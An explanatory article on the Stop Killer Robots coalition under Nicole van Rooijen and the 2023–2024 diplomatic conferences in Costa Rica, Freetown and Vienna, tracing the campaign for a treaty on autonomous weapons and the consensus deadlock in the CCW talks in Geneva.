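# Nicole van Rooijen, Stop Killer Robots and the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapons

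## The coalition, its director and the deadlock in Geneva

Nicole van Rooijen is the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons systems, which campaigners often call "killer robots". Once activated, these weapons select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. States have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, but have never agreed to negotiate binding rules there. In 2023 and 2024 several governments held their own conferences on the subject. The largest, titled "Humanity at the Crossroads", took place in Vienna in April 2024.

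Van Rooijen joined the coalition in January 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*, so she was not its director at the conferences in Costa Rica in February 2023, Freetown in April 2024, or Vienna later that month.

Van Rooijen came to the coalition from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes respect for the laws of war. She worked for it in Côte d'Ivoire, Colombia, Zimbabwe, Afghanistan, Gaza and Jordan, and her last post was head of protection for Asia and the Pacific. The coalition's announcement, *Introducing our new Executive Director*, says she spent over a decade there, while she says more than 15 years in Stop Killer Robots' *Real Stories*. The ICRC had been calling for new binding rules on autonomous weapons since May 2021, and its proposals are close to the coalition's.

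### Who ran the campaign before 2025

A group of organisations formed the coalition in October 2012 and launched it publicly in 2013. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated it until March 2021, according to her staff profile (Human Rights Watch, *Mary Wareham*). The job then passed to Article 36, a British organisation that works on reducing harm from weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2021* (2024) lists Richard Moyes of Article 36 as campaign coordinator, and the staff list in its *Annual Report 2022* (2024) shows that he still held the post when the Costa Rica conference met.

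Moyes stepped down in January 2024, and Ousman Noor, who managed the coalition's relations with governments, left the staff the same month. Members of the steering committee then coordinated the staff, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023* (2024). The coalition therefore had no campaign coordinator when it went to Freetown and Vienna three months later. Its annual reports list no successor before van Rooijen.

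The steering committee also makes the coalition's main decisions. In 2024 it had nine member organisations, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Dutch peace organisation PAX, and Maria Pia Devoto chaired it. It has since grown to twelve. Wareham and Moyes both worked for member organisations while they coordinated the campaign, and another member, Mines Action Canada, managed the campaign's money. Van Rooijen took over just as this arrangement was ending. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*, the coalition became an independent Swiss association with a secretariat in Geneva, which started operating in August 2025. By the end of that year the coalition had 301 member organisations in 76 countries, up from 183 in 66 countries in early 2022.

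Much of the lobbying takes place far from Geneva. The coalition gives small grants to members who lobby their own governments and parliaments, and these totalled $224,900 in the year to March 2024. Its research team, Automated Decision Research, records each state's position and counts the states that favour a treaty.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Under this definition, the weapon selects its own target after a person launches it. It strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a "target profile", a generalised description of what it is meant to hit. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike, as the ICRC's lawyers explain in *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*.

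An army that wants to destroy tanks on a certain road could use a remotely piloted drone. An operator watches the video, sees a tank, checks that there is no bus beside it, and fires. The drone may fly to the area on autopilot, but it is not an autonomous weapon, because a human selected the tank. The army could instead send a small explosive drone programmed to search ten kilometres of the road for an hour and dive at the first object that matches the tank profile in its software. The soldier who launches it knows what type of object it will attack and roughly where, but not which vehicle, at what minute, or who will be standing next to it.

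Russia reportedly used the KUB-BLA, an explosive drone, in Ukraine in 2022. An operator can steer it to a target by video link or, according to some reports, leave the final choice to an onboard guidance system. In its campaign timeline, *The story so far*, Stop Killer Robots counts the drone as an autonomous weapon only if it attacks based on sensor data without human approval. This distinction would make a treaty hard to enforce, since the difference may lie entirely in the software. The coalition concedes in its *Frequently asked questions* that it is difficult to verify which functions a system performs autonomously, and to what degree.

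Some technologies commonly called killer robots fall outside the definition. A weapon whose software recognises targets is not autonomous in this sense if a person must approve each attack. A program that recommends targets to human officers, such as Israel's Lavender, is not a weapon. Stop Killer Robots considers both dangerous because people under time pressure may approve whatever the software recommends, but it accepts that a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover target-recommendation programs.

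However, the definition also covers weapons already in service. According to the ICRC (2026), armed forces use autonomous systems against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. The ICRC worries that the limits on where such weapons operate and what they target are loosening.

### The treaty the coalition wants

Diplomats use the term "legally binding instrument" for either a new treaty or a protocol added to an existing one. The coalition would base such an instrument on meaningful human control, which means that people must be able to understand a weapon, limit what it does, and answer for the result. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a briefing for diplomats, Stop Killer Robots says operators must understand the system and how it interacts with its surroundings. They must also limit how long it operates, where, and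 against which types of target, tightly enough that it does what they lawfully intended.

States disagree about what the standard should require and which adjective it should use, with some preferring "sufficient" or "appropriate" control. The coalition's researchers compared government positions in 2023 and found much common ground despite the different wording. That is encouraging for negotiators, but a shared principle does not settle how much a commander must know before launching a particular weapon into a particular town.

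Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* proposes a treaty that combines prohibitions and regulations. It would ban autonomous weapons that do not allow for meaningful human control, such as those whose area or duration of operation nobody can limit, or whose mission could change without a person's approval. It would also ban all autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons, including systems that shoot down missiles, would remain lawful, but to keep control of them, users would have to understand how they work and the specific context in which they mean to use them.

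The ban on targeting people is the more demanding of the two prohibitions, because it would apply even if a commander fully controlled the weapon. The coalition defends it mainly on moral grounds, arguing that a machine that selects a person from sensor data treats that person as an object, whether civilian or soldier. The briefing adds a legal argument, taken from the ICRC, that such weapons would endanger civilians and fighters who have surrendered or are wounded. The law protects these people, but a sensor may not distinguish them from those still fighting. Not all governments that favour a treaty support this ban. Of three proposals for new rules that Austria, Pakistan and the State of Palestine put forward in Geneva in early 2023, only Pakistan's would not have prohibited systems that target humans.

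Defenders of the technology reply that autonomous weapons could be faster and more precise than soldiers, and could keep soldiers out of danger. Stop Killer Robots answers that people once said similar things about landmines and cluster munitions. That comparison is a reason not to take such promises on trust, but it does not show that they are false for autonomous weapons. The moral objection that these weapons reduce a person to data would apply even if they were more accurate than soldiers.

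### How one objection stops a mandate

Each CCW protocol covers a particular kind of weapon, and one of them bans blinding lasers. Rules on autonomous weapons could become another protocol, but the parties to the convention would first have to agree by consensus on a mandate to negotiate it. One state can therefore block a proposal that a large majority supports.

A state can object at two stages. The Group of Governmental Experts, the body in which states discuss autonomous weapons, adopts its reports and recommendations by consensus, so a state that dislikes a passage can withhold agreement until the others remove it. The remaining text goes to the annual meeting of the parties or, every five years, to a review conference, where the same state can object again. Supporters of a treaty can also withhold agreement, but doing so helps them little. If they reject a weak text, they get no text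 and perhaps no further meetings, which suits a government that did not want a treaty. So they tend to accept another round of discussion.

The Geneva talks moved slowly almost from the start. Representatives of 87 states attended the first meeting in 2014, and in 2016 the parties set up the expert group. Its first session, due in August 2017, was cancelled for lack of money. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument that would ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons. A majority of states called for a binding instrument, while many wanted a political declaration, which has no legal force. The group recommended that it keep exploring "options", and the parties gave it seven days of meetings for 2019.

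The next real opportunity was the review conference of December 2021. The expert group had sent it no recommendation, after states removed most of the substance from the group's report on the last day. At the conference, a handful of states, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to develop rules. By the coalition's count, some 70 countries wanted a treaty at the time.

In July 2022 ten states, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, submitted a plan for reaching a protocol. The report the group adopted that month contained no prohibitions or regulations. In November 2022 and again in May 2023, delegates ran out of time and continued informally, and Russia demanded that civil society organisations leave. In May it wanted the ICRC to leave too.

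This chronology comes mostly from Stop Killer Robots, which calls one of the adopted reports "hollow" and another "vacuous" and says little about the objecting governments' reasons. In their favor, the existing laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons and forbid any that are inherently indiscriminate. The ICRC points this out too, although it considers those laws insufficient. The United States was also willing to make some new commitments. In February 2023 it announced a political declaration on the responsible military use of artificial intelligence and autonomy, which the coalition dismissed as feeble. The dispute in Geneva was therefore largely about whether new commitments should be legally binding.

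In its briefing, the coalition credits the expert group's years of talks with building common ground that could serve as the basis of a treaty. But it concludes that under the consensus rule the parties are unlikely ever to agree on a mandate to negotiate one.

### Why states began to meet elsewhere

The CCW's second weakness as a forum is its limited membership. It has 128 parties, while the United Nations has 193 member states, so roughly a third of the world's governments have no part in its decisions. Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand, for example, attend the talks on autonomous weapons only as observers. The discussions also concentrate on the laws of war, although police and border forces could use these weapons too.

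A conference outside the CCW avoids these problems. The host government decides whom to invite and what to discuss, and it can choose an outcome that does not need Russian or American consent, either a communiqué (a joint political statement by the states that adopt it) or a summary issued on its own authority. In October 2022, the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt delivered a statement on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly on behalf of 70 states, an early sign that this approach could work. Four months later, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states meeting in Costa Rica called for urgent negotiations, and the West African states did the same in Freetown in April 2024.

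None of these texts has legal force, and a treaty based on them might not include the states most able to build the weapons. That is the strongest reason for staying with the CCW, where the major military powers are present and where states banned blinding lasers before they came into wide use. The coalition replies that a clear treaty would set a standard even for governments that did not join at first. It can cite the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states negotiated outside the CCW and which neither the United States nor Russia has joined. Those precedents show that a treaty is possible without the great powers, but it is much harder to say how far it would restrain them.

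### The 2026 target

In 2023, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, recommended that states conclude a treaty by 2026. He repeated the call that October with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the ICRC, where van Rooijen then worked. The ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General* asks for much the same treaty as the coalition does. Guterres and Spoljaric want states to prohibit autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects, such as those controlled by machine-learning algorithms. They describe the autonomous targeting of humans as a moral line that must not be crossed. For all other autonomous weapons, they want limits on where, when and for how long armed forces use them, on the types of target and on the scale of force. They also want a human supervisor to be able to step in and switch the weapon off.

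Guterres and Spoljaric also answer the argument that existing law is enough. They accept that the general rules apply, but point out that without a specific agreement each state can interpret them in its own way. This seems right, if incomplete, and the dispute over "meaningful", "sufficient" and "appropriate" control illustrates the problem.

The target was not binding, but it fell in the same year as the next CCW review conference, to which the expert group was due to report, and so gave governments on both sides of the argument a date to work towards. In August 2026 the two leaders renewed their appeal and warned that the risks had intensified, as Euronews reported in *UN and Red Cross warn risks have intensified* (2026). The review conference met that November and could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with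 minimal consensus* (2026).

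## The regional conferences in Costa Rica and Freetown

In 2021, three ministries in Costa Rica, which has no army, launched a national campaign on autonomous weapons with the Foundation for Peace and Democracy (FUNPADEM), a local non-governmental organisation. On 23 and 24 February 2023, the government and FUNPADEM hosted the first regional conference of states on these weapons in Belén, a town near the capital, San José. According to the announcement in Project Ploughshares' *Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Costa Rica wanted to revive the international debate and advance negotiations in the CCW and other forums.

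Nearly every government in Latin America and the Caribbean sent representatives to the Costa Rica conference. Thirteen states from outside the region observed: Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, a Just Security article by Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, gives this list and counts Russia and the United States among the countries that had consistently resisted a treaty in Geneva. The region's own governments adopted the final text, so neither country could stop it.

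Some guests pressed for binding rules. The Philippines would accept voluntary norms only if they helped bring about binding ones, according to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Costa Rica Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact*. In *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference*, Mirjana Spoljaric Egger (2023) asked the region's governments to commit jointly to negotiating a treaty. She reminded them that they had once helped stop weaker CCW rules from undermining the ban on cluster munitions.

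### The coalition's part in Costa Rica

The coalition's members held their own meeting in San José from 20 to 22 February, their first global meeting in person since the pandemic. According to Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* (2023), 68 campaigners from 29 countries attended. The theme was "digital dehumanisation", the coalition's term for reducing people to data points and using the data to make decisions that harm them.

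The meeting was also a chance for the coalition to lobby governments. Jacqulyn Kantack, a Harvard law student who took part, says the coalition invited Christian Guillermet-Fernández, Costa Rica's vice-minister for multilateral affairs, and representatives of several states to the closing session. Costa Rica in turn let non-governmental organisations make statements and sit on panels at the government conference.

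At the government conference, Docherty (2023) argued in *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons* for the coalition's two prohibitions, on systems that target people and on systems that lack meaningful human control. She argued partly from proportionality, the rule against attacks in which the expected harm to civilians outweighs the expected military advantage. Proportionality is judged by what a reasonable commander would decide, and she doubted that programmers could prepare a machine for every situation in which it would have to make that judgement. The standard is stricter in policing, because officers may use force only as a last resort, and an autonomous weapon cannot persuade a suspect to surrender.

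She also described an accountability gap. It would be difficult, and arguably unfair, to convict an operator for an attack they could neither predict nor control, and victims would struggle to sue the manufacturer. This argument may outlast the one about proportionality, which better software could weaken. Even a very accurate weapon will sometimes hit the wrong target, and someone would still have to answer for it. A court could ask whether the commander was reckless to launch the weapon, but that is a narrower question than who chose to kill a particular person.

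Docherty then urged states to leave the CCW. They could negotiate independently, as they had on landmines and cluster munitions, or start negotiations through the UN General Assembly, as they had with the treaty banning nuclear weapons. She said like-minded states had produced strong treaties by these routes in 15 months or less.

The governments took up only part of this programme. They endorsed a binding treaty with prohibitions and regulations, but did not adopt the two specific bans or turn away from the CCW. A week before the conference, in *USA announces feeble Political Declaration as international momentum for new Treaty* (2023), Stop Killer Robots already expected a communiqué calling for such a treaty. Any influence the coalition had on this main demand therefore probably came before the delegates arrived.

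### What the Belén Communiqué commits states to

In the communiqué, the states call it "paramount to maintain meaningful human control" to prevent further dehumanisation of warfare and to ensure "individual accountability and state responsibility". The second reason addresses the accountability gap Docherty describes. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever weapon they use, but it is hard to hold an individual to account for a strike that nobody specifically chose. The clause does not define control and leaves open how closely a commander must limit a weapon's area or time of operation.

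The states also implied that existing law is not enough. They invoked the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war that appeals to the principles of humanity and the public conscience, but added that the world must respond by "developing and strengthening the international legal framework".

Their central commitment is to "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation" of a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. A government can keep this commitment by speaking and voting for negotiations, without having to open them or join the resulting treaty. The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rica agrees on the need to regulate autonomous weapons* paraphrases the other commitments, which are to work actively towards common positions, to cooperate with international organisations, civil society and academia, and to keep talking within the region.

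The regional talks were meant to produce recommendations for the CCW and "other multilateral fora". Campaigners emphasized the reference to other forums. In Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023), its secretary general, Agnès Callamard, welcomed a "decision to work in alternative forums" beyond the CCW. This overstates the clause, which lists other forums alongside the CCW without ranking them. Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago welcomed possible action in the General Assembly or the UN Human Rights Council. But Varella and Acheson's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* (2023) records that Colombia, Cuba and Guatemala, which had all attended the Costa Rica conference, still supported dealing with the issue in the CCW when its parties met in November 2023. Costa Rica, speaking for a group of signatories, described a CCW protocol as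 one way to reach a treaty. Some of these governments might not have supported a communiqué that rejected the CCW outright.

The communiqué is also vague about what a treaty should ban, as its commitment refers only to "prohibitions and regulations". UNA-UK's *33 states call for urgent negotiation of new international law* (2023) suggests that the signatories would like to outlaw systems such as those that target humans, which is probably true of some of them.

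The Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka (2023) cited the text in Geneva on 6 March as a sign of momentum, and the Government of Costa Rica later invoked it when announcing a General Assembly resolution with Austria and Mexico. In Santo Domingo on 25 March, the heads of state and government of the Ibero-American countries, which include Spain and Portugal, repeated much of it almost clause for clause. However, the Cumbre Iberoamericana's *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023) calls for "negotiation" of a treaty but omits the word "urgent".

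### How many states adopted it

Most accounts, including The Tico Times' *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation* (2023), say that 33 states adopted the communiqué, which is every independent state in Latin America and the Caribbean. The New Zealand campaign's statement in Scoop, *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023), also says that 33 states backed the call, but it lists only 29 as taking part in the conference, leaving out Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023), a statement from May of that year, counts 32 adopting states.

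Governments that sent nobody may have endorsed the text from their capitals, which would explain the gap between 29 and 33. Costa Rica's November 2023 statement offers some support for the higher figure. It referred to 36 signatories of the Belén text, the Ibero-American text or both, which leaves 33 without Andorra, Portugal and Spain, the three European members of the Ibero-American group. The Belén total could still be 32 if one Latin American state joined only the later text. None of these accounts lists the adopting states, so "more than 30" is the safest figure.

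Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) points out that the conference involved Caribbean states with no seat in the CCW. Their participation matters more than the total number of states. Many other governments in the region already supported binding rules, so these newcomers were a large part of what Belén added. *Strained missions*, a study based on interviews with diplomats, describes how small states struggle to find the time and expertise to follow even the Geneva meetings that are open to them. A two-day meeting closer to home demands less of them, and in the General Assembly, where decisions do not require consensus, each has the same vote as a major military power.

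### The American and Dutch alternatives

Eight days before the Belén Communiqué, the United States and the Netherlands put forward much less demanding texts, neither of which proposed new international law. On 16 February 2023, at a conference on military artificial intelligence in The Hague, the United States announced its political declaration, a set of non-binding guidelines on best practice. The Netherlands, which hosted the conference with South Korea, issued a "call to action" the same day and later published a list of 57 countries that had endorsed it. In the call to action, governments warn that adopting artificial intelligence too slowly could put a state at a military disadvantage, while adopting it too early, without enough testing, could cause unintended harm.

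The coalition called both vague, but its stronger criticism was that the United States had retreated from its own position. In a joint proposal at the UN talks, the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom had recognised the need to prohibit some autonomous weapons, but the new US declaration contained no prohibitions.

The Belén Communiqué is no more binding than the American and Dutch texts. Its signatories want a treaty, whereas those texts leave states free to develop the weapons as long as they respect existing law and principles. But the American declaration came from a country that is building the technology. A government without such a programme gives up little by calling for a ban, and none of the ten countries that Docherty and Wareham name as investing heavily in autonomous weapons and related artificial intelligence is in Latin America or the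 Caribbean.

### The Caribbean declaration

In September 2023 Caribbean governments went further than they had in Belén. The crime and security agency of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) held a two-day conference in Port of Spain, with support from the office of Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general. This time the coalition was a partner, along with one of its members, the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International.

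In the declaration that followed on 6 September, as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023), the states supported a treaty that would prohibit "unpredictable or uncontrollable" autonomous weapons that can use force without meaningful human control, and those "designed or employed to apply force against persons". It would regulate the rest. These two bans are essentially the coalition's, but their wording is closer to the ICRC's. In *Autonomous weapons represent an urgent humanitarian priority today* (2023), a statement made in Geneva that March, the ICRC had asked states to prohibit "unpredictable" weapons and those "designed or used to apply force against persons".

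The Caribbean states' concerns also extended beyond war to policing, border security, discrimination and the risk that criminals or terrorists would obtain the weapons. They explicitly encouraged work in the General Assembly but did not designate it as the place for negotiations.

### Freetown, April 2024

Seven months later, on 17 and 18 April 2024, Sierra Leone hosted members of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) in Freetown for the first African regional meeting on autonomous weapons. Its diplomats in Geneva led the preparations, with the Centre for Accountability and Rule of Law as a civil society partner. *Keynote Address by His Excellency Brigadier General (Retired) Dr. Julius Maada Bio* (Bio, 2024), the president's opening speech, described the meeting as a response to Guterres's call for a treaty by 2026. Bio said he was encouraged by the work of the Latin American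 and Caribbean states and wanted West Africa to help shape global norms too.

Bio's main argument was about regional security. Sierra Leone has lived through a devastating armed conflict, and he said that because autonomous weapons are easy to copy and transfer, insurgents, terrorists and criminals could acquire them and use them against fragile states.

Members of the coalition took part in the conference. Richard Moyes, who had stepped down as its coordinator in January, represented his own organisation on an expert panel, where he spoke about combining prohibitions with regulations, according to Article 36's *Sierra Leone Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspect*. In the year before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had given small grants for national campaigning in three ECOWAS countries, Ghana, Nigeria and Togo.

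It is uncertain which governments took part in the Freetown conference. ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024) was issued in the name of "representatives of ECOWAS Member States" without naming any country, and Article 36 mentions only "government officials" among those attending. Stop Killer Robots' *ECOWAS states adopt Freetown Communiqué* does not list them either. ECOWAS then had fifteen members, but Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger had announced in January that they were leaving. The communiqué alone does not establish that all fifteen were supporters.

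The Freetown communiqué places more emphasis than the Belén communiqué on who might acquire autonomous weapons. The representatives blame inadequate international regulation of the arms trade for worsening conflict, terrorism and internal unrest in West Africa. They expect autonomous weapons to be traded and to reach criminal networks and armed groups. They also fear an arms race that would undermine efforts to build peace through economic and political integration.

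A treaty between states would only partly address this. Docherty argued in Costa Rica that binding rules can influence even armed groups by stigmatising a weapon, and a ban on production would reduce the supply. But the Freetown commitments do not mention export controls or a ban on transfers, which would deal with the region's worry most directly.

### The four Freetown commitments

The representatives committed to supporting the "urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument" with specific prohibitions and regulations. They also promised to strengthen regional cooperation, advance common positions, and work with international organisations, civil society and academia.

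The fourth commitment is harder to interpret because the representatives "endorse the process of working towards the emergence of a common regional position", but also describe that position as already "articulated in the communiqué" and pledge to implement it. Perhaps they agreed on the goal of a treaty and left its contents for later. Unlike the Caribbean states, they did not say which weapons the treaty should ban.

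Published versions of the first commitment differ by one word. The full text hosted by Article 36 says the instrument should accord with international law and "ethical principles", while Reaching Critical Will's *ECOWAS member states call for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) quotes "ethical perspectives". "Principles" sounds firmer, but "perspectives" matches the Belén text. Neither version specifies what ethics would require, so the difference has little practical effect.

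The Freetown conference probably won the treaty few new supporters. The African Group, through which African states coordinate on disarmament, had already called for a binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control in Geneva in 2021, and the communiqué refers to that statement. The conference added an argument for the treaty based on West African security and a commitment to keep pursuing it as a region.

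The representatives were also cautious about timing. The Belén states could hardly have endorsed the 2026 target, since Guterres did not propose it until that July. In Freetown, Bio mentioned the date in his speech, but the communiqué refers to Guterres's call without giving the year. It also does not specify a forum for the negotiations. Article 36 wanted states to use the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto, and urged them to commit to negotiations when they met in Vienna at the end of the month.

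## The Vienna conference of April 2024

Austria hosted the "Humanity at the Crossroads" conference on 29 and 30 April 2024 in the Hofburg, the former imperial palace in Vienna. Governments from every region attended, eleven days after the Freetown meeting ended. Shortly before the conference opened, Michael Klare (2024) reported in *Diplomatic Debate Over Autonomous Weapons Heats Up* that its official aims were to make the problems of autonomous weapons better known and to "build momentum" for international rules.

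Austria timed the conference around a report on autonomous weapons that the United Nations General Assembly had requested from Guterres in December 2023. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian foreign ministry's director for disarmament, told Klare that the conference should supply expert material for the report and encourage governments to send in their views. Austria was also competing with the United States. In March the State Department had hosted about 150 people at the University of Maryland, from nearly all of the 52 countries that had endorsed the US political declaration, to discuss how to carry it out.

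Austria had already held one conference on the subject, which Reaching Critical Will's *Austria's conference on autonomous weapons* describes. On 17 April 2024 the Austrian parliament adopted an all-party motion urging the government to keep working for a treaty, according to the submission Austria later sent to Guterres.

The same submission gives the final attendance as over 1,000 people, including delegates from 144 states. Early reports gave lower figures. On the first day the foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, welcomed more than 900 guests from 142 states, and Computer Weekly's *Global majority united on multilateral regulation of AI weapons* counted 140 countries. Vindobona's *Vienna Conference Ended with Call for Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) still used the opening figures a week later. Even the lowest count exceeds the number of parties to the CCW. Kiribati,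 which has only observer status in the Geneva talks, made a statement in Vienna.

### How Austria built the programme

The conference opened with speeches and two panels of ministers and senior officials. Four expert panels followed, two each day, and governments and organisations made statements on the last afternoon. The expert panels covered, in order, technology and the future of conflict, human control and accountability under the law, human dignity and the ethics of algorithms, and the wider relationship between people and machines.

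Each expert panel was moderated by an Austrian official and an official from a country that had hosted its own meeting. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists Robert Karoma of Sierra Leone on the legal panel and Jan Michael Gomez of the Philippines on the ethics panel. Both countries had hosted regional meetings. Christian Guillermet Fernández, by then Costa Rica's ambassador in Geneva, moderated the last panel with Kmentt. The coalition had invited him to its closing session in San José the year before. The fourth co-moderator came from the Netherlands, which had hosted the 2023 conference on military artificial intelligence.

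The foreign ministers of Costa Rica and Sierra Leone sat on the high-level panels. Costa Rica's minister, Arnoldo André Tinoco, said that a growing majority was becoming a "critical mass" of states committed to a treaty. Timothy Musa Kabba of Sierra Leone recalled technologies that had reached Africa with colonialism, such as steamboats, which he linked to the slave trade. He feared that artificial intelligence could do similar harm.

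No official from the United States, Russia, China or the United Kingdom sat on either high-level panel. Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a 'Killer Robots' Treaty* (2024) reports that nearly every speaker stressed the need for urgent action, but the host had picked most of the speakers. The statements on the second afternoon, when any government could ask for the floor, are a better guide to what states thought.

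### The coalition in Vienna

On Sunday 28 April, the day before the conference, the coalition organised a civil society forum, "Action at the Crossroads", at the Palais Wertheim with the Austrian Red Cross and PAX. The ministry's outline of the conference, reposted in Sharing4Good's *2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls the forum independent of the government's event, but Article 36's *Vienna Conference* says the organisers worked in partnership with the Austrian government. The organisers and the government were on good terms, since Kmentt spoke at the forum.

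About 180 people registered, and the 38 speakers included Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines. The forum's programme, *Action at the Crossroads*, offered four parallel streams. One used art and a virtual reality experience to show campaigners how to attract public interest, another examined existing weapons and their precursors, and a third covered digital dehumanisation and the case for a ban on targeting people. In the fourth, participants planned their advocacy for the rest of 2024, including how to approach parliaments and how to use the government conferences and Guterres's request for views.

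According to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024*, the coalition also worked with Austria before and during the conference to get as many states as possible to attend. It is impossible to tell how many governments came because of this lobbying. The coalition and two of its members also paid for ten young delegates from nine countries to take part in both events.

About 60 of the coalition's campaigners attended the conference. The coalition spoke third in the statements session, after the Philippines and Mexico and before 54 other governments. Reaching Critical Will lists the coalition's speaker only as "Ms."; van Rooijen did not join the coalition until January 2025. Five more organisations spoke at the end, including the coalition members Article 36, Amnesty International and Soka Gakkai.

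Speaking for Article 36, Elizabeth Minor asked willing states to start negotiations in a forum where a "highly militarised minority" could not block progress (*Remarks to Vienna conference on autonomous weapons and the challenge of regulation*, 2024). If they waited, she argued, the countries already using autonomous weapons would set the norms through practice. She also asked governments that had voiced only general ethical concerns, for example about biased data, to recognise that weapons which target people raise the most fundamental ethical problem, and to support a specific ban on them.

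### The arguments for new rules

Schallenberg called the occasion "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation". Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and Schallenberg meant that governments had little time left to agree on rules. Andreas Bilgeri, an Austrian diplomat who co-moderated the legal panel, explains the reasoning in *Autonomous Weapons Systems – Current International Discussions* (2024). Bilgeri expects that without a treaty the most advanced states will present everyone else with a fait accompli and a patchwork of national policies.

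The comparison with atomic weapons is not encouraging, since governments failed to agree on international control of them after 1945 and an arms race followed. It is also loose, because a nuclear bomb requires scarce material and large industrial plants, while the technology for autonomous weapons is accessible to armed groups as well as states, as the ICRC's president told the conference. Early rules may therefore matter more for autonomous weapons than they did for nuclear ones, but they would be harder to enforce.

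The keynote speaker was Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. He first warned against trusting promises of precision. In the passages that DailyAI quotes, he mentioned a system that mistook a referee's bald head for the football, and self-driving cars that killed pedestrians because they could not recognise jaywalking. A similar mistake by a weapon, he said, could start a war nobody wanted. He then argued that if engineers solved this problem, weapons that could distinguish perfectly between people would make it much easier to carry out genocide, or to kill everyone with a particular characteristic.

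Better technology weakens the first of these arguments and strengthens the second, so Tallinn's speech is a more complete answer than most to the claim that autonomous weapons will be more accurate than soldiers. But a treaty would hardly deter a government planning genocide, so the second argument depends on whether a ban would keep such weapons off the market, where that government could buy them.

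Mirjana Spoljaric asked how a soldier could judge that an attack would not cause excessive harm to civilians without knowing exactly what the weapon would strike, or where, or when. Her *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric to the Vienna Conference* (2024) repeated the two bans and the 2026 deadline from her joint call with Guterres. She said that reports of autonomous weapons being used in current wars were "difficult to verify definitively". To those who doubted that a treaty would work without the major powers, she replied that states had adopted seven new treaties on the laws of war in three decades. In her view, these had saved lives and influenced arms manufacturers even though some states never ratified them.

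The coalition wants operators to understand both the weapon and its surroundings because they cannot otherwise predict what it will do, Richard Moyes explained, according to the summary of his remarks in The Decoder's *Experts call for swift action against autonomous weapons in "Oppenheimer moment"*. For example, the operator of the drone that searches a road for tanks might know that its software sometimes confuses tanks with large farm machinery. That knowledge is of little use unless the operator also knows whether farmers are harvesting along that road.

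Moyes derived both parts of the coalition's treaty from this requirement. Operators can understand a situation only within limits, so a treaty has to restrict how they use the weapon. States should prohibit any system that nobody could use in a way that meets these obligations. At a side event he added that weapon reviews, the legal checks a state makes before it adopts a new weapon, would help to apply a treaty but could not replace one. Bilgeri points out that a system based on machine learning may change after the lawyers have examined it.

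On the second day, speakers on the ethics panel argued that violence directed by algorithms dehumanises the operators as well as the targets, according to Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons reduce moral agency and devalue human life*.

### Reservations about a treaty and its forum

Fifty-six governments made statements, well under half of those attending. *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation* (Klare, 2024) reports that most states at the conference supported negotiations on a treaty, including Brazil, Egypt, Germany, Pakistan and South Africa, but "most" can only describe the governments that spoke. The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan and Turkey said that the CCW remained the most appropriate forum. Klare also suggests that the majority wanted to abandon the CCW, but a government can support a treaty and still prefer to negotiate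 it there.

Russia and China also spoke, but Klare does not report what either said. In its 2024 written submission to Guterres, Russia said it would be counterproductive to move the issue to any other international platform, "including the UN".

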